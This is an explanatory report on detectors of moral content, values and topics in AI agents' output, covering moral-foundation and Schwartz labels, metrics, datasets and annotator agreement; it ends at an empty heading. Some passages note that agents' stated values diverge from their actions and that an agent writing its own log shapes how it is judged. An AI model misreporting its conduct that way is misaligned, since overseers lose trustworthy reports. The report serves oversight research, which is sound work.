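# Detecting moral content and topics in text to check and steer AI agents

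## What moral and topic detectors are, and why agents need them

A moral detector is a program that identifies whether and how a text expresses a moral judgement or a value. A topic detector identifies the subject or subjects of a text. Researchers and developers run both on the output of AI agents, which are programs that hold conversations and carry out tasks on people's behalf. Most agents now run on large language models (LLMs). A detector's input can be a sentence, one turn of a dialogue, or a written description of something the agent did.

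Suppose an agent manages a clinic's appointments. A patient writes, "Please move my friend Dana to the top of the waiting list." The agent replies, "I can't do that. It would be unfair to the people who have waited longer." The patient then asks when the clinic opens on Saturday, and the agent answers that it opens at nine.

A topic detector would return "medical appointments" for the request and the refusal, perhaps with "friendship" added for the request, and "opening hours" for the exchange about Saturday. A moral detector would label the refusal as a moral judgement about fairness, against queue-jumping. It would return nothing for the exchange about Saturday or for the request, which asks for something questionable but contains no judgement of anyone. The clinic would still have to check the list to find out whether Dana's name moved, because neither output shows this.

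### Subject, judgement, value and action

A text can be about a moral subject without taking a side. "The ethics committee meets on Tuesday to discuss organ donation" is about medical ethics but makes no moral judgement, while "Selling places on the transplant list is wrong" makes one on nearly the same topic. "I'd rather work out my own treatment plan than follow the standard one" expresses a value, independence, without calling anyone right or wrong. An agent that doesn't change the waiting list when a user pressures it to is acting on a value, whether or not it writes anything about fairness.

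These distinctions are not always clear in real texts. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* defines everyday moral dilemmas as difficult situations in daily life where the morally appropriate action is uncertain, so a person who describes one may not have judged it yet. Other texts describe a wrong and leave the reader to judge it. In *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, participants read about a boy who skips a line because his friend works there, then rate how wrong that is.

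Much of the research doesn't distinguish these terms either. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 never define the moral terms they use. Some treat "morality", "value" and "moral foundation" as synonyms. Others take descriptive data, which records people's moral judgments, and use it to build a model that labels actions right or wrong. In this report, a moral detector only describes moral content. For example, it can identify that an agent called queue-jumping unfair, but it doesn't assess whether the agent was right.

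*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) describes ValueJudge, a detector that uses two LLM prompts to separate mentioning a value from expressing it. The first prompt finds the values in a text. The second gives each value a stance: +1 if the text encourages acting on it, −1 if the text discourages that, and 0 if the text discusses the value neutrally. "Many people look for security in a job" would get 0 for security, and "Take the permanent post, you need the security" would get +1.

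The gap between expressing a value and acting on it is wider, and no prompt closes it. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten LLMs and 47 people a standard values questionnaire, then asked them to choose among four written actions in each of several dilemmas drawn from Reddit. The values they reported and the values behind their choices correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested behavior more directly by putting agents into 394 simulated software environments and scoring the record of what each agent did. When they gave four models the same items as both multiple-choice questions and agent tasks, the models' value priorities differed between the two formats.

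### Moral Foundations Theory

A detector needs a set of categories to identify what kind of moral content a text contains. The most common set comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, moral judgements grow out of several innate concerns, or foundations, which each culture shapes differently. The theory describes how people judge and does not recommend any of these concerns. Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice. The emotions in the table come from *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024), and the sentences are illustrations.

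| Foundation | Typical emotions | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | "Leaving the dog in a hot car was cruel." |
| Fairness / cheating | Anger, gratitude, guilt | "She did half the work, so she should get half the money." |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Group pride, rage at traitors | "You don't walk out on your team the night before the final." |
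| Authority / subversion | Respect, fear | "He had no business talking to the judge like that." |
| Sanctity / degradation | Disgust | "A graveyard is no place for a beer tent." |

Sanctity is also called purity. The list of five is not settled. Proponents of the theory have since proposed splitting fairness into equality and proportionality, and liberty and honour are possible additions. Zangari and colleagues report a Swedish study in which five factors fitted questionnaire answers better than two or three, though not especially well.

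In practice, the categories also catch more than moral judgements. For *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023), trained assistants labelled snippets of recorded conversation. The paper's examples include "I love you too sweet pea" under care and "Ew. That looks disgusting" under degradation, though neither speaker is judging anyone's conduct. Anyone reading the output of a detector trained on such labels needs to know that it will flag affection and revulsion as well as moral judgements.

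### The Schwartz circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory covers values in general, including many that are not moral. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and guide people's lives. The original theory has ten values, arranged in a circle. Self-direction and stimulation, the values of openness to change, are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement are opposite universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to). Hedonism sits between stimulation and achievement.

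How close two values sit on the circle depends on whether a person can serve both in one act. Defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation, so they are compatible and sit side by side. The same act violates conformity, so conformity and self-direction are opposed. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times.

The refined version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. It splits security, for example, into personal and societal security. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not. A detector with a single "security" label would miss this difference. Schwartz and colleagues also stress that the values form a continuum, so the borders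 between neighbours are fuzzy. Mistaking stimulation for its neighbour self-direction is therefore a smaller error than mistaking conformity for self-direction, but the usual metrics count both equally.

### Several labels for one text

The sentence "The nurses earned that bonus, and it would be cruel to take it back now" appeals to both fairness and care. A classifier that can assign only one label per text will miss at least one of them. Multi-label classification avoids this by predicting yes or no separately for each label, so a text can receive several labels, one, or none.

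Atari and colleagues used an encoder, a language model of the BERT family that developers fine-tune to output labels instead of text. For each Facebook post, it produced ten probabilities, one for each virtue and each vice. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to label or grade text, can do the same by listing every label that applies. Topic detectors also need to allow several labels per text, since a conversation about the price of insulin is about both medicine and money.

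### How to score a detector

Suppose annotators, people who label texts by hand, find a moral judgement in 5 of 100 turns from the clinic agent's conversations, while the detector flags 10. A 5% rate of moral judgements is realistic, since Atari and colleagues found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 snippets of recorded talk and in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts.

| | Detector flags the turn | Detector does not | Total |
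|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement present | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No moral judgement | 6 | 89 | 95 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

All the standard measures except one follow from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct flags ÷ all flags | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Recall | Correct flags ÷ all true cases | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.53 |
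| False negative rate | Missed cases ÷ all true cases | 1/5 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ all non-cases | 6/95 = 6.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and (1 − false positive rate) | 0.87 |

The detector's plain accuracy, the share of turns it labels correctly, is 93%. A program that never flags anything would score 95% on the same turns, so researchers avoid plain accuracy for rare labels. Under balanced accuracy, that program would score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

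Six of the detector's ten flags are wrong, despite a false positive rate of only 6.3%, because turns without a judgement outnumber those with one nineteen to one. Precision and F1 therefore depend on how common the label is. If half of the 100 turns contained a judgement and the detector's two error rates stayed the same, its F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.86. An F1 from a test set full of moral texts is a poor guide to performance on ordinary conversation. With several labels, researchers often report the macro-F1, the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

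The remaining measure, ROC-AUC, requires the detector's scores as well as its decisions. Most detectors give each text a score and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen moral turn scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one. The 100 turns contain 5 × 95 = 475 such pairs, so if the moral turn scores higher in 437 of them, ROC-AUC is 0.92. A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still have a badly placed threshold.

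### Value-aware agents, and three uses for a detector

A value-aligned agent behaves in keeping with a given set of values, however it comes to do so. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a value-aware agent as one that also represents values explicitly and can reason with and about them. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), which covers the European value-awareness project VALAWAI among others, compares value awareness to firefighters knowing a building's layout and being able to explain why they went in by one door and not another. The clinic's agent would be aligned if its software blocked changes to the list, and value-aware if it could connect the request to fairness and give that as its reason.

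Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split the task into two parts. A grounding function g measures how far an option serves each value, and a value system is a set of weights w that set how much each value counts. An option's worth is the weighted sum w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … over all the values. Suppose an agent is advising someone who hates their job. "Stay until you find another" scores +1 on security and 0 on self-direction, while "Quit and try what you want" scores −1 and +1. With weights of 0.3 for security and 0.7 for self-direction, quitting is worth 0.4 and staying 0.3. With weights of 0.5 each, staying is worth 0.5 and quitting 0. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn both parts from behaviour in simulated firefighting and route choice. When the options are texts, a moral detector can supply g.

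Reasoning about its values does not necessarily make an agent follow them. Rakshit and colleagues had four models state which values their advice should encourage and then give the advice, with or without written reasoning beforehand. In three of the four, reasoning first made the advice match the stated values less well; for GPT-4o, the macro-F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.42. Gemini-3-Flash improved slightly. The differences are small and depend on labels from ValueJudge, which agreed only moderately well with human labels (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.62). The statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out bias in ValueJudge. Still, the result gives little reason to trust an agent's own account of its values, which is the main argument for using an outside detector.

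The simplest use of a detector is to run it on what an agent wrote and compare the result with the agent's stated values, the explicit list or profile it is supposed to follow. When there is no such list, a detector can be used to find out which values the agent expresses. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), an LLM reads the assistant's side of a conversation and names, in one to four words, each value the assistant expresses, or answers "none".

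Steering feeds the detector's output back into the agent. The system can reject or rewrite a reply before the user sees it, or change the probabilities of the agent's next actions, a method called policy shaping. Rakshit and colleagues found that rewriting the finished reply brought it closer to the stated values more reliably than repairing the reasoning did. They used ValueJudge both to find what needed repair and to label values for their alignment scores, so a systematic error in ValueJudge could look like an improvement.

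To measure a population, researchers count labels across many texts from many speakers. In a survey by Atari and colleagues, people guessed that about 21.5% of their conversations touched on morality, several times the share found in recorded conversations. Researchers now count labels the same way in agent societies, where many AI agents talk or act with one another over time.

Which errors are acceptable depends on how the detector is used. A person who checks the ten flagged clinic turns can discard the six false alarms in a minute, but an automatic rewriter would change six harmless replies. A researcher who only counts flags would report that 10% of turns contain a moral judgement, twice the true figure.

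### From labels to use

A detector's output depends on a series of earlier decisions. Someone chooses the labels, annotators apply them, and an aggregation rule, such as majority vote, combines their differing answers into one reference label per text. A developer then trains an encoder on those labels or writes a prompt for an LLM judge, tests the result against other reference labels, and runs it on an agent's words or on descriptions of its actions.

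Errors pass down this chain, and later steps do not always expose them. If the labelling guide does not separate moral subjects from moral judgements, annotators will mark the ethics committee's agenda as moral, the detector will learn to do the same, and a test built with the same guide will score the mistake as correct.

A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. The true share of moral turns equals the flagged share minus the false positive rate, divided by recall minus the false positive rate. For the clinic, that gives (0.10 − 0.063) ÷ (0.80 − 0.063), or 5%, which is right. But the correction can fail under domain shift, a difference between the texts a detector learned from and those it is applied to. Suppose the researcher moves on to a different agent whose 100 turns also contain 5 judgements, but whose style causes twice as many false positives, so the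 detector flags 16 turns. With the old error rates, the corrected estimate is 13% instead of 5%.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 LLMs and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the strongest models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those that human labels supported. The risk of a different conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models, and it was highest when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels produced false discoveries about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

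## Deciding what the moral detector should label

The first choice in building a moral detector is what its labels should describe. Suppose a user asks an agent, "My brother calls in sick to go fishing. Should I tell our boss?" The agent replies, "It isn't fair on the people who cover his shifts. But he's your brother, so you should keep this to yourself." The table lists the label for that reply under each of the main schemes.

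| What the label describes | Label for this reply |
|---|---|
| Moral content | Present |
| Right or wrong | "Wrong", if most of the people behind the training labels would tell the boss |
| Moral foundations | Loyalty, fairness |
| Schwartz values | Benevolence, universalism |
| Rules of thumb | "You should stand by your family" (the reply agrees). "It is wrong to help someone cheat their co-workers" (the reply disagrees). |
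| Moralizing | Yes, because the reply uses loyalty to support a demand: keep quiet |

An overseer, whoever is responsible for checking the agent, learns something different from each row. A dataset's name doesn't reliably show which row it belongs in. Vida and colleagues found that researchers often use "moral", "ethical" and "value" interchangeably. One paper in their survey calls Moral Foundations Theory an ethical framework, although the theory only describes how people judge. A developer therefore has to read a dataset's labelling guide and some of its examples before reusing it.

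### Moral content, present or absent

The simplest detector marks each text as moral or not. This is enough to count the moral turns or find the few worth reading among thousands. The label doesn't show what the agent advised about the brother, since "Tell your boss, it's wrong to cover for him" would also be marked moral.

Even this label needs a rule about what counts as moral. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) criticises Delphi, an early model that judged actions, for mixing moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is health advice. It returned "you shouldn't" for Mormons drinking coffee, where the reason is religious, and for pregnant women drinking coffee, where the reason is medical. The paper also notes that "Should I do my homework?" can be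 a question about the speaker's wishes, goals or obligations. Agents often give practical advice, so a detector that treats every "should" as moral will flag much of it.

### Right or wrong

A verdict model predicts whether people would call an action right or wrong, so strictly speaking it is not a moral detector. But verdict models were an early and influential attempt to have software assign moral labels, and their problems explain much of the later work.

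*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. The scenarios are meant to be clear-cut. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, excluded examples on which annotators disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a detector can handle contested cases like the brother's.

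Delphi covered a wider range of situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. It labelled "killing a bear" as "it's wrong", "killing a bear to save a child" as "it's okay", and "killing a bear to please a child" as "it's wrong". Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time.

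The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and its weaknesses soon became apparent. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" and rated it "wasteful" only at $15 billion. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested Delphi on 38 statements of human rights applied to 213 social groups. It failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases and was most biased against groups such as poor and homeless people. It also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean. Most of its training judgements came from educated, white Americans.

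Talat and colleagues object to the task itself. They argue that the output "it's wrong" is prescriptive, even if developers call the model descriptive, and that an average of opinions can't replace the debate through which people revise their norms. An overseer can avoid part of this problem by reading the output as a forecast of what a particular crowd would say. But an agent that refuses an action because of that forecast is still treating the crowd's opinion as a rule.

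Other verdict models learned from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who is to blame. The forum remains a popular source, and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses a dataset of over 7 million of its verdicts. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), an early collection, contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgements. In a sample of these, 54.4% of judgements blamed the other party, 29.8% the storyteller, 4.8% everybody and 8.9% nobody, while the rest asked for more information. Lourie and colleagues point out that a score of 0.5 from an ordinary classifier is ambiguous, because the model may be unsure what people think or confident that they are evenly divided. An overseer might want a better model in the first case and a human decision in the second.

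Blame also depends on how someone tells the story. *The Blame Game*, by Xi and Singh, analysed 32,696 posts and found that post authors who described themselves in less powerful words received less blame. It also found that men were more likely to receive blame, whether they were the author or the other party.

LLMs' moral judgments also depend on how a story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 assign blame in 2,939 posts and in rewritten versions of them. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of the models' ordinary inconsistency. Retelling the story in a neutral first or third person changed 24.3%. The wording and layout of the prompt had a larger effect. Across three prompt formats, a model gave the same verdict every time in only 35.7% of cases. This is a serious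 problem for checking agents, because the verdict depends on how someone describes what the agent did, and if the agent writes its own log, it writes that description.

### Foundations and values

Labels for moral foundations or Schwartz values record the reasons in a text. From the labels "loyalty" and "fairness", an overseer can learn which concerns an agent raised and compare them with the agent's stated values, but can't tell which concern decided the agent's advice. For example, the reply "I know he's your brother, but it isn't fair on the people who cover his shifts, so tell your boss" would receive both labels, and so would a reply that put loyalty first and advised against telling the boss. Adding a stance to each label, as ValueJudge does, would distinguish the two replies.

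Such labels can expose differences that verdicts miss. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and LLMs' judgements of 1,618 Reddit dilemmas and the reasons they gave, which it sorted into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the LLMs' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Some of this gap is expected, because the study compared a few models with thousands of commenters. But the models drew on a narrower range of values even for dilemmas where people largely agreed and the models' verdicts matched theirs well.

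### The rule behind a reply

A more detailed label states the moral rule that a reply follows or breaks. Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, collected such rules for chatbot replies. They call them rules of thumb: each combines a judgement with an action and makes sense out of context, as in "Breaking the law is wrong." The corpus contains 38,000 pairs of a prompt and a reply, with 99,000 distinct rules. Ziems and colleagues built it in six steps:

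1. They started with nearly 5 million questions from the forum r/AskReddit. They kept 217,700 for which both the question and the top answer contained a word from a moral dictionary and a strongly subjective word.
2. They put each question to three chatbots (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo), which produced 653,100 replies.
3. They kept replies that contained a word from the moral dictionary and that a BERT classifier rated as morally relevant, understandable, specific and on topic. About 93,500 remained, and they took a random subset for annotation.
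4. Three annotators read each pair independently, and each wrote one rule of thumb for it.
5. Each annotator labelled their own rule with nine attributes. Three are whether the reply agrees with the rule, how many people worldwide would accept the rule, and how bad it is to break it. The other six are moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty.
6. Each annotator wrote a revised answer that followed their rule or stayed neutral.

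Several conflicting rules can apply to one reply. When asked whether it smoked marijuana illegally, one chatbot replied that it did so to relax and that the drug helped with anxiety. Ziems and colleagues list four rules for this exchange. The reply breaks the rules against harmful substances and lawbreaking, but it agrees with the rules that trying recreational drugs is okay and that people should be able to use any treatment that works.

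This rule is probably the most informative label for a human overseer, because it gives a reason in words and shows which side the reply takes. But it is an annotator's interpretation, and there is no evidence that the chatbot used it to produce the reply. The annotators also had a particular outlook, since all of them worked in the United States and only 25% leaned conservative.

Generating the rules automatically adds more errors. The best model that Ziems and colleagues trained produced an irrelevant rule nearly 28% of the time. On rules written by people, the better classifier reached an F1 of 0.76 for whether the reply agreed with the rule and 0.75 for care, but only 0.41 for sanctity.

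The corpus also differs from an agent's normal output. Its filters selected replies full of moral words, so it offers little evidence about false alarms on routine exchanges, such as questions about opening hours. Its chatbots were far weaker than current agents and made odd mistakes. One answered a question about its latest romantic interest with "I discovered how much I love my sister." That sentence is harmless on its own, so a detector needs the user's question as input along with the reply.

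### Moralizing as a speech act

An overseer may care less about an agent's moral opinions than about whether it uses them to push people. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, label this directly. A passage counts as a moralization if it meets three criteria:

- **Moral value:** it invokes a value such as freedom, safety or equality.
- **Demand:** it calls for an action or judgement, openly or by implication.
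- **Argumentative link:** it uses the value to justify the demand.

The sentence "We should introduce a refugee cap in order to ensure the safety of Germans" meets all three criteria. A sentence reporting that researchers collected data on child poverty contains moral vocabulary but no demand, so it counts as neutral. The corpus contains 11,503 German passages labeled with this distinction, drawn from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor.

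Implied demands are hard to label. Becker and colleagues count the complaint that women still earn less than men, despite constitutional equality, as a demand because it implies that women should be paid equally. By that reasoning, an agent that only remarks "Your brother is being dishonest" might be implying that he should stop.

Becker and colleagues tested how consistently people and models apply the definition by comparing their labels on 150 passages. Three experts from the project, two student assistants and five LLMs labelled the passages, each LLM with seven different prompts. The human annotators read the same detailed instructions as the models.

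| Source of the labels | Share labelled as moralization |
|---|---|
| Corpus reference labels | 49% |
| Experts (average) | 38% |
| Students | 23–24% |
| LLMs | 59% |

Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between students and experts to the experts' familiarity with the project, since the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than the project's definition. If so, the written instructions alone did not fully convey that definition. The experts agreed with one another more than any other group did. The LLMs agreed more with the students than with the experts, though their overall rate was closer to the experts' rate.

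Most disagreements were partial. At least 80% of the model runs opposed at least 80% of the people on only 12 passages. When the models flagged a passage that most people considered neutral, the usual causes were moral words in a neutral description, missing context, or a borderline case that could reasonably go either way. When the models missed a moralization, it was most often because they failed to detect a demand, especially an implied one. A claim that an agent moralizes in 40% of its replies therefore means little unless it specifies who or what applied the definition.

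The reference labels are also inconsistent between the training and test portions of the corpus. In the test portion, three experts reviewed passages first labelled neutral and found 278 more moralizations. The training portion did not get this review, which is the main reason its share of moralizations is 18%, compared with 45% in the test portion. A detector trained on those labels would learn to miss some of the moralizations labelled in the test portion.

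### One score or several

A single right-or-wrong score can hide a conflict between values. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, argue that a situation involves one or more values and that people weight those values differently. In a debate about immigration, one person may put fairness first and want equal opportunities for everyone, while another puts loyalty first and worries about preserving the group's identity. A single score records only the prevailing judgment, or an average that matches neither person's view.

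Averaging a detector's scores across values can hide a moral conflict, as in the brother's case. Suppose the detector scores advice from −1 to +1 on each value. "Keep quiet" scores +1 on loyalty and −1 on fairness, while "The clinic opens at nine" scores 0 on both. Both replies average 0, though only the advice about the brother involves a moral conflict that an overseer might want to review.

However, an agent that has to answer the user needs more than a list of values. "Tell your boss" scores −1 on loyalty and +1 on fairness, and the scores alone don't rank the two answers. As with the advice about quitting a job, the ranking depends on how much weight each value gets. Applying the weights produces one number per option, so a pluralist scheme only postpones the judgement that a verdict model makes immediately.

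Postponing the choice of weights is still useful because it lets someone choose them openly. In a verdict model, the weights are implicit in the training labels, and changing them means retraining the model. With separate labels, an overseer can take the weights from the agent's stated values and still see the conflicts behind a total score. An overseer could also estimate the weights from data. Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values that Reddit users commonly invoke for a dilemma's topic and prompted LLMs to reason with them, which improved the models' alignment with people by 64.3%. However, those values may not be the ones an overseer wants.

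Explicit rules can also settle conflicts. A hybrid version of Delphi by Jiang and colleagues splits a situation into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child". It applies Delphi and ten general moral principles to each part, then searches for the most consistent overall verdict. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the developers still had to choose the principles.

Separate labels are also harder to produce reliably. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people sorted LLMs' free-form advice into five blame categories and agreed on 66.1% of cases. Reducing the categories to whether the narrator was at fault raised agreement to 88.7%. Park and colleagues found a similar difficulty in training. Earlier researchers had shown that sentence embeddings, which represent sentences as lists of numbers, contain a direction running from "do" to "don't" without any moral training.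 But when Park and colleagues trained embeddings on tweets, the ten virtues and vices of Moral Foundations Theory formed visible clusters only if the training used human labels.

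## Collecting human labels and handling disagreement

After choosing the labels, a developer needs people to apply them, and people often disagree about moral content. Suppose the agent in the fishing-trip conversation had replied, "Your co-workers have been covering your brother's shifts for months." One annotator might label this "fairness" because it hints at an injustice. Two others might read it as a plain statement of fact and label it "non-moral". The developer then has to decide whether to train the detector to treat the reply as fairness, as non-moral, or as something in between.

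### Three English corpora

Research on moral foundations in English text relies heavily on three labelled collections. Skorski and Landowska (2025) give these counts for the versions they analysed in *Beyond Human Judgment*.

| | Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | News data behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 33,686 tweets on seven topics | 17,885 comments from 12 forums | 54,867 passages |
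| Annotators | 23, trained | 6, trained | 654 crowdworkers |
| Annotations | 128,454 | 61,226 | 73,001 |

The original corpus papers give somewhat different figures. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) reports 35,108 tweets and 13 annotators, and the Reddit corpus paper reports 16,123 comments.

Hoover and colleagues chose topics likely to attract moral language, such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. Moral tweets were still too rare for random sampling, so for each topic they used software to score how closely each tweet resembled words for each of ten virtues and vices. They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each virtue and vice, then added 500 with scores near zero.

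The annotators were undergraduates at the University of Southern California, and 10 of the 13 described themselves as liberal. They trained in repeated sessions. For each tweet, they decided whether it had any moral content, picked the moral foundation that fit it best, and added any others that applied. They marked virtues and vices separately, because a tweet that condemns harm doesn't necessarily express care.

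Hoover and colleagues told annotators to rely mainly on what a tweet states and to avoid guessing what its author meant. This is sometimes impossible. In an example from their guide, a tweet that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible" is clearly moral, but a secular liberal might have written it about women's rights (fairness) and a conservative Christian about the sanctity of life. Annotators usually can't tell who the author is. Hoover and colleagues therefore advise against training people until they agree on such cases, since this would hide the ambiguity without resolving it.

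At least three trained annotators labelled each comment in the Reddit corpus, using eight categories, with fairness split into equality and proportionality. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) combined all three collections and found that they describe the foundations consistently.

The news data come from a different kind of task, whose designers argued that moral judgements are quick intuitions, which a large crowd captures better than a few trained experts. They recruited 854 Americans, chosen to match the population by gender and political affiliation, and 557 finished the work. Each person read 20 news articles, was given one foundation at random for each article, and highlighted the passages that reflected it. The dictionary built from these highlights keeps some of the disagreement in its word scores. If annotators looking for care highlight "kill" in 400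 of the 500 places they see it, the word gets a care score of 0.8.

The drawback is that a passage without a highlight is hard to interpret, because the annotator may have judged that the foundation was absent or may have skimmed past the passage. The designers also dropped articles that contained no words from an older moral dictionary, so the news data, like the Twitter sample, contain more moral language than an agent's routine conversations.

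### How far annotators agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two annotators label the same way. For a rare label, this share is high even if they never agree on a positive case, so researchers adjust it. Kappa, the usual adjustment for chance, can be very low for such labels. PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, avoids this by fixing chance agreement at one half. For a yes-or-no label, it equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of cases on which the annotators agree.

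Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can handle missing labels, so it is useful when each annotator labels only some of the texts.

Suppose two annotators each label 10 of 100 tweets "sanctity", with 5 tweets in common. They disagree on 10 tweets and agree on 90, so PABAK is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. Shuffling their labels would produce disagreement on about 18 tweets, so alpha is about 1 − 10/18, or 0.44. PABAK makes the agreement look strong because it counts the 85 tweets that neither annotator flagged. Alpha better reflects that they agreed on only 5 of the 15 tweets that either one flagged.

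Skorski and Landowska calculated PABAK for all three collections.

| Collection | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any moral content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Reddit | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| News | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

For care, a PABAK of 0.71 means that pairs of Twitter annotators agreed about 86% of the time, while 0.33 means that pairs of news annotators agreed about 67% of the time. Lack of training may explain some of this gap, but the design of the news task probably contributes too, because the news data contain only positive labels and so lack the many easy cases where everyone agrees that nothing moral is present. The score for any moral content is 1.00 for the same reason, since every passage in the data has at least one highlight and the annotators had no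 way to disagree.

High PABAK scores for loyalty, authority and sanctity on Reddit don't necessarily mean that people recognise these foundations easily, since PABAK rises when a label is rare. In the Twitter corpus's hate-speech tweets, for example, only 6 of 4,961 have purity as a final label, and PABAK for purity is 0.98 while kappa is 0.10. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the whole Twitter corpus and found low to moderate agreement, which was clearly lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

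Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge "canceling", reports an average alpha of 0.50 when annotators labelled a text's stance but only 0.22 when they judged how acceptable it was. This is a reason to check agents using labels for what a reply expresses rather than for whether it is acceptable.

### Turning several labels into one

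The majority rule marks a label as present if most annotators chose it, and the any-annotator rule does so if at least one did. Small details of these rules can change many labels. Hoover and colleagues defined a majority as at least 50%, so two votes out of four were enough, and most of their election tweets had four annotators. Among the election labels decided by an even number of annotators, 61% were ties that this rule counted as positive.

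*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* uses the any-annotator rule on the grounds that people overlook moral content more often than they see it where there is none. Skorski and Landowska estimate that annotators across the three collections missed 52.7% of true cases on average and wrongly flagged 10.1% of non-cases.

Take three annotators with roughly these error rates, who make their mistakes independently, and suppose that 20% of texts truly express fairness.

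| | One annotator | Majority of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases missed | 53% | 54% | 15% |
| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| Share of all texts flagged | 17% | 11% | 39% |

The majority rule removes most false alarms but misses slightly more true cases than a single annotator would. The any-annotator rule finds most true cases but flags nearly twice as many texts as it should. If 20% of an agent's replies actually involve fairness, a researcher could therefore report 11% under the majority rule or 39% under the any-annotator rule, using the same annotations. The choice of rule can also change which detector performs best in a test.

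### The Dawid-Skene model

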